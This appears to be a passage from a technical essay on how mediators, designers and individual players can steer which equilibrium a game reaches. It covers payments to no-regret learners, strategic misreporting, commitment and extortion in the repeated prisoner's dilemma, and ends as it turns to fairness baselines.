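Each player now does better by choosing Bach, whatever the other does, so both go there and get 4 and 1, and the interested party pays nothing. To send them to Stravinsky instead, the interested party promises player 1 slightly over 4, and player 2 slightly over 1, for going to Stravinsky if the other goes to Bach. This also costs the party nothing. The two schemes differ only in the reserves needed to make the promises believable, which are about 2 units for Bach and about 4 for Stravinsky.

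Promises of this kind fall between selecting an equilibrium and changing the game. They change the payoffs of other outcomes but leave those of the target outcome as they were. In chicken, a promise to pay driver 1 slightly over 2 after a crash is a form of insurance, and it makes going straight driver 1's best choice whatever driver 2 does. Driver 2 can no longer resist by threatening to go straight as well. A second promise, to pay driver 2 slightly over 1 for swerving when driver 1 also swerves, makes swerving dominant for driver 2. Neither promise has to be paid, because driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves.

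When a target involves chance, the interested party needs one more tool, because it sees only the players' actions and not the coin tosses behind them. It can toss the coins itself, send each player a private recommendation, and promise a large sum to anyone who obeys when somebody else does not. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this makes obeying a dominant strategy, at no cost to the interested party, for every correlated equilibrium. An interested party with enough credit can therefore bring about any of the four plans in the chicken table without paying anything.

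They write that the interested party may act "in service of the community or for its own benefits". Their opening example could fit either motive. Two users choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a user who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value to each user. The interested party promises to pay user 1 10 if both pick the fast server, and to pay user 2 the same if both pick the slow one. User 1 then takes the fast server and user 2 the slow one. If the two promises were swapped, user 2 would get the fast server and user 1 the slow one, and the total value would be the same.

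The same example is vulnerable to collusion, a problem Monderer and Tennenholtz leave for later work. If both users pick the fast server, user 1 collects the promised 10 and the pair have 16 to share instead of 10. Smaller promises prevent this. If user 1 is promised slightly over 1 and user 2 slightly over 4, no joint scheme gives them more in total than the intended outcome. The interested party must know the payoffs well to set the promises that precisely.

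They also leave open what happens when several interested parties want different outcomes. Controlling the equilibrium without paying depends on having no rival, as Bach or Stravinsky shows. Suppose one sponsor makes the Bach promises and a rival makes the Stravinsky promises. A player who expects the other to choose Bach now prefers Stravinsky, by 4.1 to 4 for player 1 and by 1.1 to 1 for player 2. A player who expects the other to choose Stravinsky prefers Bach, by 2.1 to 2. Both original equilibria disappear. In the two pure equilibria that replace them, the players go to different concerts and both sponsors have to pay.

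### Steering players who learn

Software agents often adjust by trial and error rather than by reasoning about dominated strategies, and we may know only that their average regret shrinks towards zero. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) ask in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* whether a mediator can lead such learners to a chosen equilibrium while paying them less and less per round.

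Take a one-shot game that the players repeat for T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and let the target be a pure Nash equilibrium, one without randomising. The mediator picks a small bonus α and pays after each round as follows:

1. A player who departs from the target gets nothing.
2. A player who keeps to the target gets α if everyone else keeps to it too.
3. A player who keeps to the target while somebody else departs gets 1 + α.

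The third payment covers anything the player could have gained by reacting when the others depart from their target actions. The target action therefore earns the player at least α more than any alternative, whatever the others do, and each round a player spends on another action adds at least α to that player's regret.

With two players, 100 million rounds and a bonus α of 0.01, if each learner's total regret, counting the payments, stays below 10,000, neither can play off target in more than 10,000 ÷ 0.01 = 1 million rounds, or 1% of the total. The average payment to each is at most about 0.02 per round, half from the bonus and half from the compensation. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, as it does for standard algorithms, the best choice of α makes both the average payment and the share of rounds off target shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4). Halving both therefore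 takes sixteen times as many rounds and increases the total payment eightfold.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the total has to grow, because no fixed budget, however large, is enough for every game. Their example has two equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B, and the mediator wants B. Learners could choose A whenever it is still an equilibrium with that round's offers included, and otherwise choose a combination that costs the mediator more than half a unit. A budget of 100 pays for at most 200 such rounds. After that the learners stay at A forever, and their regret never exceeds what the square-root rule allows. These learners are designed to be stubborn, but a mediator who knows only that regret is shrinking cannot rule them out.

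Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with learners who get stuck in a poor equilibrium. In their stag hunt, learners from three of four starting points reach the worse equilibrium without payments, but reach the better one with payments that fade over time. However, their theorem allows any pure equilibrium as the target, and the proof doesn't depend on the target's welfare. In Bach or Stravinsky, a mediator could use these payments to move learners from either concert to the other.

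Payments alone cannot steer learners to every mixed equilibrium. In the proof, two players get 1 each for matching and −1 each for failing to match, and the mediator wants to minimise their welfare. In the worst equilibrium, each player tosses a coin and gets 0 on average. Learners can avoid it by settling on a matching pair of actions whenever one remains an equilibrium. To stop both pairs from being equilibria, the mediator must offer payments that it then has to keep making. The proof uses a mediator that minimises welfare for convenience, and Zhang and colleagues note that adding a third player with suitable payoffs would turn the example into one about maximising welfare.

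The mediator can remove this obstacle by sending private recommendations, which make "follow the advice" a pure strategy in a slightly larger game that the payment scheme can target. The mediator can then induce any correlated equilibrium, including the ones that are worst for the players.

### When the mediator sees only what happened

In a game with several stages, such as poker, a mediator who watches the play doesn't learn what players would have done in situations that never came up. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering can then fail under any fixed cap on individual payments, even when the target is the equilibrium with the highest welfare.

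Their example is a stag hunt that works for any number of players. With 100 players, chance picks one of 101 equally likely events. In each of 100 events, a different player chooses alone and gets 1/2 for Hare or 0 for Stag. In the remaining event, all the players choose in turn, starting from a random one. If all choose Stag, they get 1 each, but as soon as one chooses Hare, the round ends and everyone gets 0. A player choosing doesn't know which event has occurred. Everyone choosing Stag is an equilibrium. Everyone choosing Hare is also an equilibrium, but it gives half the total welfare.

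Suppose all the players are choosing Hare and the mediator wants them to choose Stag. If the mediator offered a bonus simply for choosing Stag, it would have to keep paying forever once the players reached the target. It could instead reward a player who goes first in the group event, chooses Stag, and is followed by a player who chooses Hare. That happens to a given player once in 10,100 rounds, so the bonus must exceed 50 to outweigh the reward for Hare.

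Zhang and colleagues analyse only how a mediator can move players from Hare to Stag, the better equilibrium. Moving them from Stag to Hare costs the mediator little. If all the players are choosing Stag, the mediator can offer 1 unit to anyone who plays Hare in a round where someone else plays Stag. Hare then beats Stag whatever the others do, and once everyone has switched to Hare, the mediator pays nothing. A cap of 10 units per payment would stop a mediator from leading these players to the better equilibrium but not to the worse one.

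Steering players to the better equilibrium becomes possible if the cap on payments can rise as the game goes on. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the largest payment grows as T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds, and the bound on the average payment shrinks as T^(−1/8), so halving that bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

In their experiments, far smaller payments were enough. They tested the scheme on three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, and on small games about smuggling, battleships and ride-sharing. The players all used CFR+, a standard algorithm for reducing regret in such games. The mediator computed the best equilibrium in advance, waited ten rounds, and then began to pay. In every game and for every type of equilibrium, the players moved to the mediator's optimum. Larger payments got them there faster but cost more. In most cases, a payment cap of no more than 8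 was enough to bring them to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

In the games where players can gain together, the mediator maximised total welfare. Payoffs in Kuhn poker always sum to zero, so Zhang and colleagues had the mediator maximise player 1's payoff instead. Apart from the mediator's payments, player 1's gains came from the other two players. The experiment is direct evidence that the method works for a partisan mediator, but it tested only small games, software players and a mediator who knew all the payoffs.

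### When the mediator does not know the payoffs

A mediator can learn players' preferences by paying them, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. With a single learner, the mediator lowers the payment after each round for the actions the learner has been choosing and raises it for the others. On average, the payments settle where they exactly cancel the learner's preferences, so the mediator can infer the preferences from the payments. With several learners, the mediator pays all but one to keep their actions fixed and studies the remaining one, using signals to stop what the learners learn in one exercise from affecting another. Doubling the precision takes about four times as many rounds.

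The mediator then works out which equilibrium maximises its own payoff minus what it pays, and steers the learners there. It may keep paying for ever if the outcome is worth it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no mediator can guarantee itself a better long-run average, even one who knew the payoffs from the start.

Their method can't recover all the information needed to maximise the players' welfare. A learner's choices depend only on how its payoffs differ between its own actions. Suppose player 1 in Bach or Stravinsky got an extra 5 whenever player 2 went to Stravinsky, wherever player 1 went. Player 1 would behave exactly as before, but the total payoff at Stravinsky would be 9 instead of 4, compared with 5 at Bach. A mediator can't tell these two games apart by watching the players and paying them. A mediator with its own aim can therefore learn all it needs from behaviour, but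 one that wants to maximise the players' welfare needs further information, which it could perhaps get by asking them.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several stages, for a mediator who sees only the play that occurs, and solves a problem that earlier work on steering had left open. The mediator's average shortfall from its own best equilibrium shrinks roughly with T to the power −1/4, and its average payments with T to the power −1/8. The result depends on a strong assumption about the learners. The mediator labels each round with a context, and every player must keep a separate memory for each label and resume it when the label returns. Software might do this if its developers built it to, but the theorem does not cover an ordinary learner that carries its habits from one context to the next.

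### Writing a game with only one outcome

A designer who can write the rules of the game need not steer the players. If every correlated equilibrium leads to the same outcome, learners that reduce the right kind of regret will approach it by themselves. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, determine when a designer can write such a game. Their designer has a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the players' preferences, but only the players know the true state.

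Banerjee and colleagues prove that a designer can implement a rule in correlated equilibrium if and only if the rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity. This condition applies whenever the rule picks outcome x in one state but not in another. It requires that some player, the whistle-blower, likes an alternative y no better than x in the first state but strictly prefers y to x in the second. If the others report the first state when the second is true, the whistle-blower can expose them by asking for y. The whistle-blower has no reason to ask for y when the report is true.

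In their mechanism, each player reports everybody's preferences twice. The designer draws one player's second report and applies the rule to it, unless another player's account of their own preferences contradicts it. If so, the designer usually switches to the challenger's alternative and fines the player whose report was challenged. Further fines deter players from contradicting themselves. In equilibrium nobody challenges anyone, and no money changes hands. Banerjee and colleagues also simulated a buyer and a seller who knew nothing about each other's preferences and adjusted their reports by regret matching, a simple learning rule that favours the actions a player regrets not having taken. The pair converged to the outcome the designer wanted.

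Maskin monotonicity limits what a designer can achieve, but it does not ensure fairness. A rule that always picks player 1's favourite outcome satisfies it, because the choice changes only when player 1 comes to prefer another outcome.

### Unequal pay for identical workers

In the cases so far, the harm has come from actors with partisan or hostile aims, but an actor who only wants to rule out a bad equilibrium may also treat people unequally. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004) proves this for a manager who wants everyone in a team to work.

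In one example, two identical workers share a project. Working lowers a worker's own payoff by 1. The project succeeds with probability 1/4 if neither works, 1/2 if one does and 1 if both do. The manager cannot see who worked and can only promise each worker a bonus v if the project succeeds.

If the other worker is working, effort raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so it pays when v/2 is at least 1, that is, when v is at least 2. If the other is shirking, effort raises the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, and v must be at least 4. (At the exact thresholds workers are indifferent, so the manager adds a tiny amount to each bonus.)

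| Bonuses | Is both working an equilibrium? | Is both shirking an equilibrium? | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 4 and 2 | Yes | No | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | Yes | No | 8 |

With bonuses of 2 each, each worker gets 1 after the cost of effort if both work, and 0.5 if both shirk. But a worker who expects the other to shirk will shirk too, so both shirking is an equilibrium. To remove it, the manager must make at least one of them willing to work alone, which takes a bonus of 4. The other then expects a colleague who works, and needs only 2. Paying both 4 would cost the manager 2 more for no extra benefit. After the cost of effort, one worker gets 3 and the other gets 1 for the same work, and the manager can choose who gets which.

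Winter proves that the cheapest scheme pays every worker a different amount if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker who makes an effort raises the chance of success by more than the one before. In lecture slides with the same title, Winter (2024) gives an example with three workers whose costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so differences in cost too small to measure determine which worker earns about four times as much as another. If the costs were exactly equal, the manager could use any criterion to decide who gets which bonus, including a prejudiced one, at no extra expense.

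The unequal pay depends on the workers' inability to act together. If they can switch from shirking to working as a group, bonuses of 2 each are enough, because each worker prefers both working to both shirking. Winter shows that equal bonuses are then optimal if there are increasing returns. In this example, the better-paid worker loses 2 when the workers can act as a group, the other gains nothing, and the manager keeps the difference.

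The manager may also be able to reorganise the work. *Incentives and discrimination* (Hatakeyama, 2025) lets the firm choose how individual efforts combine as well as the bonuses. In one example, two consultants must produce an analysis and a report. If each takes one task, the project fails unless both work. If each does half of both tasks, the project has a 50% chance of success when only one works. Each consultant's effort then adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success whether or not the other works, so if effort costs each of them 1, a bonus of 2 each is enough. These equal bonuses total 4, less than Winter's 6. Hatakeyama proves that equal pay is always the cheapest choice for a firm with a wide enough range of technologies. A firm that can't divide its tasks this way must still choose between paying unequally, paying more, and risking the equilibrium in which nobody works.

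## Proofs that one player can tilt the outcome from inside the game

A mediator who maximises total welfare needs to know the payoffs, and often only the players can supply them. Each player therefore has some influence over the choice without owning the mediator or paying anyone.

### Exaggerating one's payoffs

Player 2 can gain by lying to a utilitarian mediator, which picks the equilibrium with the highest reported total. If player 2 reports k times the true payoffs, the reported totals are 4 + k at Bach and 2 + 2k at Stravinsky, so the mediator switches from Bach to Stravinsky once k exceeds 2. Player 2 then gets 2 instead of 1, player 1 gets 2 instead of 4, and the true total falls from 5 to 4.

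Player 1 can exaggerate too. If player 1 multiplies their payoffs by m, the totals become 4m + k and 2m + 2k, and the mediator chooses Stravinsky only if k is more than 2m. Only the ratio of the two exaggerations matters, so if both players triple their payoffs, the mediator chooses Bach, as it would if both were honest. The losing player can always raise their claim again unless reports are limited, in which case the result depends on how much each player can exaggerate.

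The mediator can't detect the lie by watching play, because rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change how that player behaves. If the payoffs are worth a known amount of money, the mediator can expose the lie by offering payments. A player 2 who triples their reported payoffs claims to lose 6 by missing Stravinsky when player 1 is there, but would go to Bach for a payment of slightly over 2. Putting everyone's payoffs on a common scale would also prevent this kind of lie, although somebody would have to choose the scale.

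### A learning rule that finds the highest total

Software agents can sometimes find the outcome with the highest total payoff without reporting their own payoffs to anyone. A learning rule is "completely uncoupled" if each player uses only its own past actions and payoffs. Engineers want such rules for systems like wind farms, where each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it and nobody has an accurate model of how much.

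Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, ask what happens when one player departs from a rule of this kind. They start with one that Marden, Young and Pao published in 2014. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε sets the amount of randomness. Each player keeps a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a "mood", which is either content or discontent. In every round:

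1. A content player repeats its baseline action, but with probability εᶜ it tries a different one. The constant c is at least the number of players.
2. A discontent player picks an action at random.
3. A content player whose action and payoff both match the baseline stays content.
4. Any other player takes its latest action and payoff u as the new baseline. It becomes content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), where b is a constant between 0 and 1, and otherwise discontent.

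A higher payoff makes a player more likely to become content, but play settles only when everybody is content with the same joint action. With two players, the chance that both accept their latest payoffs is the product of their separate chances, ε^(b(2 − u₁ − u₂)). Multiplying the probabilities adds the payoffs in the exponent, so the players are most likely to settle on the joint action with the highest total payoff. After that, only an experiment can disturb them, and experiments are about equally rare at every joint action.

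Shah and Marden's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0.8, and the other gets nothing. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, two discontent players who have just cooperated both become content with probability 0.01. The probability is about 0.004 if only one of them defected and about 0.0006 if both did.

As ε approaches zero, the share of time the players spend at a joint action with the highest total payoff approaches 1. This theorem holds for any finite game in which every group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside it.

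The selected joint action need not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma it is mutual cooperation, although either player could gain 0.3 by defecting. A player who experiments with defection gets 0.8, but the other player's payoff drops to zero. This almost always makes the other player discontent, so they start acting at random and the gain soon disappears.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. At ε = 0.01, the players settle on mutual cooperation only about 2.5 times as often as on either lopsided outcome. Raising that ratio to 100 would require ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Each player would then experiment about once in 10²⁰ rounds, so no wind farm will reach the theorem's limit this way.

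### Players who are harder to please

A larger constant b makes a player harder to satisfy. At ε = 0.01, a player with b = 1/2 becomes content with probability 0.63 after a payoff of 0.8 and 0.32 after a payoff of 0.5. With b = 1, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10. The second player is therefore about four times as likely to become content after the better payoff as after the worse one, compared with about twice as likely for the first.

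Shah and Marden prove that if player j uses bⱼ while everyone else uses b, the group ends up maximising

the sum of the other players' payoffs + (bⱼ / b) × player j's payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1 uses b = 1 and player 2 uses b = 1/2, so player 1's payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while player 1 defecting alone scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The players therefore settle on player 1 defecting alone, which gives player 1 0.8 and player 2 nothing. In Bach or Stravinsky, with the payoffs divided by 10 to fit the scale, player 2 gets Stravinsky only if their payoff counts more than twice as much as player 1's, the same threshold as for false reports.

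A designer can block this by giving everyone b = 1, the highest value allowed, but player 1 can then deviate by switching to a different learning rule, which Shah and Marden construct. Under this rule, the deviant never experiments, but it sometimes becomes discontent without any outside cause, and does so much more often when its payoff is low. With their settings for the prisoner's dilemma and ε = 0.01, the deviant abandons mutual cooperation about one round in three, but its favourite outcome only about one round in 840. Other players following the original rule can't settle until the deviant gets what it wants. Shah and Marden prove that as ε shrinks, the group spends nearly all its time at outcomes that give the deviant its highest payoff in the whole game. To choose the settings, the deviant must know that highest payoff and the smallest gap between any two of its payoffs.

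A player can also disrupt the original rule without any plan, by acting at random for ever. The others then stay discontent almost all the time, and every joint action comes up equally often in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 doesn't gain by always cooperating or always defecting, because player 2 learns to defect in both cases. In Bach or Stravinsky, however, a player can gain by repeating one action. If player 2 always goes to Stravinsky, player 1 can only go to Bach alone or join player 2, and learns to go to Stravinsky.

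### Why changing the learning rule does not remove the problem

Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule that always finds the highest total gives some player in some game a reason to depart from it, so choosing a different rule of this kind would not remove these weaknesses. In their proof, player 1 follows the rule exactly except that, after each round, it enters a distorted number in place of the payoff it received. Since the rule uses only a player's own actions and payoffs, play proceeds as it would in a game where the distorted numbers were the true payoffs, and the rule finds the highest total in that game.

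| Outcome | True payoffs | True total | Number player 1 enters | Total with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Player 1 defects alone | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Player 2 defects alone | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

If player 1 reports its payoffs honestly, it gets 0.5. If it distorts them, the players settle on the outcome where only player 1 defects, which gives player 1 0.8. The distorted report ranks player 1's outcomes in their true order and exaggerates only how much better the best one is.

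If both players use the same trick, each lopsided outcome has a distorted total of 0.9 and mutual cooperation has only 0.04. The players therefore end up at a lopsided outcome, where the true total is 0.8 instead of 1. If each is equally likely to be the winner, they average 0.4 each. The choice of learning rule is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, because distorting is better for each player whatever the other does (0.8 against 0.5 if the other is honest, 0.4 against 0 if not), yet both would prefer that nobody distorted.

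The same argument applies to a rule that selects only among equilibria, even though such a rule would never select defecting alone, which is not an equilibrium. If a completely uncoupled rule always found the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, player 2 in Bach or Stravinsky could enter three times the true payoffs and get Stravinsky.

When one outcome is best for every player, nobody has a reason to move the group away from it, so the theorem doesn't mean that somebody gains by cheating in every game. Shah and Marden suggest that rules that let players communicate might be more robust, because players under a completely uncoupled rule can't detect someone who deviates from it.

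### Learning rules that favour the least satisfied player

A player who explores more can have the same advantage when learning does select equilibria. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, study players who hold beliefs about each other's strategies and choose nearly the best reply. Players occasionally test their beliefs against what the others have done, and draw a new belief at random if the two don't match. A player whose belief passes the test may still draw a new one, with probability ξ^(fᵢ(u)), where ξ is a small number, u is the payoff the player expects, and fᵢ is an increasing function that Yang and Wu call a utility transformation. Players therefore explore more when they expect lower payoffs.

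They prove that as ξ shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time at the approximate Nash equilibria where the lowest transformed payoff is as high as possible. The least satisfied player is by far the most likely to upset an arrangement, so the arrangements that satisfy that player best last longest. If everyone has the same transformation, the learning process maximises egalitarian welfare. In Bach or Stravinsky, it therefore selects Stravinsky.

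A designer who assigns players different transformations can make the process favour one of them. In Yang and Wu's example, two people choose between the opera, which pays (2, 1), and football, which pays (1, 2). With identical transformations, the two outcomes tie. If the designer's transformation subtracts 0.1 from player 2's payoffs, the lowest transformed payoff is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at football, so the process selects football and player 2 gets 2. More generally, if one player's transformed payoff is always the lowest, the process selects that player's favourite equilibrium, however badly the others do there.

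Under an egalitarian rule, a player gains by seeming worse off, not by seeming to have more at stake as under a utilitarian rule. Player 1 in Bach or Stravinsky could enter a quarter of the true payoffs, which gives 1 at Bach and 0.5 at Stravinsky. These are then the lowest figures at each equilibrium, and the process selects Bach because its lowest figure is higher.

### Committing first

A player can also influence the outcome without distorting anything, by making a commitment that the others must respond to. In Bach or Stravinsky, whoever commits first gets their favourite concert, but this only selects an existing equilibrium. In other games, the player who commits first can do better than in any equilibrium. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example.

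| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players choose at the same time, player 1 does better with U whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and plays L, so both get 1. If player 1 can commit to D, player 2 plays R, so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 still gets 1.

Player 1 can do better still by committing to a random choice. If player 1 plays U and D with equal probability, L and R are equally good for player 2. Suppose player 2 breaks the tie by playing R, which player 1 could ensure by making D very slightly more likely. Player 1 then averages 2.5 and player 2 averages 0.5. Compared with the first commitment, this moves half a unit from player 2 to player 1 and leaves the total at 3. Player 2 gets no more than they could have guaranteed themselves by tossing a coin between L and R.

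Conitzer says the commitment must be absolute and the follower must see it before acting. An announcement alone isn't enough here, because player 1 would rather play U whatever player 2 does, and player 2 knows that. If player 1 commits to choosing at random, player 2 must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Security forces can sometimes meet these conditions because potential attackers can watch their patrols. Researchers have used such models to randomise police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport.

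Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how close this is to the mediator's problem. Their leader commits to a probability distribution over joint actions, draws one, tells each of the other players their part and plays the remaining part. To find the best distribution for the leader, they take the linear program for correlated equilibrium and make two changes:

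1. The objective is the leader's payoff.
2. The leader's own obedience constraints disappear, because a committed player cannot disobey.

Commitment removes the leader's incentive constraints but keeps the other players'. Removing constraints can't lower the leader's maximum payoff, so the leader gets at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium of the original game. With only one follower, the leader does not need private messages, because some optimal plan gives the follower the same recommendation every time. The leader can simply commit to a random strategy of its own. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, had already proved the comparison with Nash and correlated equilibrium for two players, including games with ties.

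The power to commit can therefore help a player more than a mediator who acts only in that player's interest. In Conitzer's example, such a mediator could not raise player 1's payoff above 1, because playing U and L is the only correlated equilibrium. Player 1 could get 2.5 by committing.

Commitment doesn't always hurt the followers. In a three-player example from Conitzer and Korzhyk, a refuge manager wants a lion to come into the open, and would prefer to meet it there. The lion wants to avoid people and can always hide. A photographer will leave home only if the chance of finding the lion is high enough. The manager does best by committing to toss a coin between two open places, go to one and direct the lion to the other. The photographer can't tell which place the lion is in, so stays at home. The lion gets its highest possible payoff, and the manager gets a payoff of 1. Without the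 commitment, the manager would go where the lion was, so the lion would have no reason to trust the directions.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Commitment does not help a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the other player defects regardless. In the repeated game, a player can commit to a strategy that responds to the other player's moves. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that some of these strategies fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does.

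Take the usual payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects alone. An extortioner with a factor of 3 enforces

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is therefore three times the opponent's. One strategy that does this depends only on the previous round. In the table, x and y are the extortioner's and the opponent's payoffs in that round.

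| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from the previous round | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson derived the relation with determinants, but Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a much shorter proof, which he credits to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. The third column gives the change from the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, to its chance of cooperating next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling for ever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column also averages zero, which is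 the relation above. The proof makes no assumption about the opponent, who may have a long memory and change strategy at any time.

The opponent can raise their own average only by raising the extortioner's three times as fast, and does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and both players get 3 in those rounds. In the other rounds the extortioner gets 5 and the opponent gets nothing. The extortioner therefore averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent 21/11, or about 1.91. Their total is 5.64, compared with 6 for steady mutual cooperation, so extortion reduces the total and splits it less equally.

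Raising the extortion factor brings the extortioner limited gains. With a factor of 5, the extortioner's best average rises only to 3.94, while the opponent's falls to 1.59. As the factor grows further, these averages approach 4.33 and 1. The opponent has less and less reason to cooperate, because mutual defection would also give it 1.

Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who repeatedly made small strategy changes that raised their own score. In every run, the opponent ended up giving the extortioner the highest score available. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, proved that every path of such changes leads to the same maximum scores, as long as the opponent keeps improving and doesn't slow to a halt. The proof covers opponents who adjust smoothly and ignore what the extortioner might do in response. Experiments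 can test whether trained agents and people behave this way.

The same mathematics also allows a fairer strategy. Setting the factor to 1 forces both players to get the same average payoff. One version of this strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Chen and Zinger's result implies that the strategy will lead a selfish learner to cooperate fully, with a payoff of 3 for each player.

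### Why extortion depends on commitment

Extortion and unconditional cooperation do not form a Nash equilibrium. Always cooperating is the opponent's best reply to the extortioner, but the extortioner could then earn 5 a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting. The extortioner has to keep cooperating in most rounds to make the opponent's cooperation worthwhile.

Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. An opponent who refuses by always defecting brings both players' averages down to 1, a loss of 0.91 a round for the opponent and 2.73 for the extortioner. Refusal may therefore win better terms if the extortioner is watching and able to change strategy, but it achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and stopped watching.

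Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each enforces a factor of 3 against the other, both relations can hold only when each averages a payoff of 1. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared extortion with four familiar strategies, including tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, in a version of the game where a cooperator gives up some payoff to increase the other player's. No Nash equilibrium among the five strategies included extortion.

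The payoffs of 3.73 and 1.91 can still arise in equilibrium. Both are above 1, the lowest payoff that either player can be forced to accept, so by the folk theorem patient players can sustain them without either player committing to a strategy. But the disadvantaged player must then be ready to punish any attempt to take more, and an unconditional cooperator never punishes.

Akin identifies strategies that support equal cooperation without binding anyone. A player using what he calls a good strategy, such as tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and keeps cooperating after every round of mutual cooperation. An opponent can average 3 or more against it only if both players average exactly 3, so an opponent who pushes the player's average below 3 also gets less than 3. When both players use good strategies, they get 3 each and neither can gain by switching strategies.

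## Arguments about which choice of equilibrium is fair

The two players of a prisoner's dilemma have the same options and the same payoffs, so few people would object to an outcome that gives them 3 each. Fairness is harder to judge in Bach or Stravinsky, because player 1 has more at stake than player 2. People can disagree about which concert is fair even if nobody lies about their payoffs and nobody owns the mediator. Marris and colleagues worried about gains that unfairly come at the expense of other players. To identify such gains, we need a baseline for measuring who has lost something and a rule for deciding which losses are unfair.

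### What a loss is measured against

If both players go to Bach, player 2 gets 1. Whether that is a loss depends on what it is compared with. The table shows the change in payoff for player 1, then player 2.

| Baseline | Payoffs at the baseline | Change at Bach | Change at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game: both stay at home | 0, 0 | +4, +1 | +2, +2 |
| Each randomises alone | 1.33, 0.67 | +2.67, +0.33 | +0.67, +1.33 |
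| A fair coin picks the concert | 3, 1.5 | +1, −0.5 | −1, +0.5 |
| The other concert | 2, 2 or 4, 1 | +2, −1 | −2, +1 |

Staying at home is the most lenient baseline. Both players prefer either concert to staying at home, so by that standard neither choice wrongs anybody. This baseline suits people who are free to refuse the game. If player 2 could do something alone worth 1.2, Bach would leave them worse off than refusing.

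Uncoordinated play is a reasonable guess about what two strangers would do without a mediator. Bach also passes the test of leaving neither player worse off than that, although player 1 gets eight times as much of the improvement as player 2. In this game, each player can guarantee themselves their uncoordinated average without help, so every equilibrium passes, including any a partisan mediator would pick. The test is stricter in chicken, where a driver who randomises averages 4.67 but can guarantee only 2. A mediator who always sends driver 1 straight therefore fails it.

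Whichever concert is chosen, one player is worse off than they would be at the other. Player 2 gets 1 less at Bach than at Stravinsky, and player 1 gets 2 less at Stravinsky than at Bach. Since either choice leaves someone worse off, this comparison can't identify a wrong, but it does show how much the choice matters to each player.

The fair-coin baseline comes closest to capturing what people usually mean by favouritism, which is that someone does worse than they would have under an impartial chooser. But an impartial utilitarian would have picked Bach, and by that standard player 2 has no complaint. Anyone using this baseline must therefore first decide what impartiality requires.

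The players may also disagree about what would have happened by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each driver in chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss as an improvement. Similarly, if player 1 expects to end up at the Bach concert and player 2 expects to end up at the Stravinsky concert, any compromise looks like a loss to at least one of them. Each player also has a reason to pretend to have such an expectation.

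### Four rules for a shared lottery

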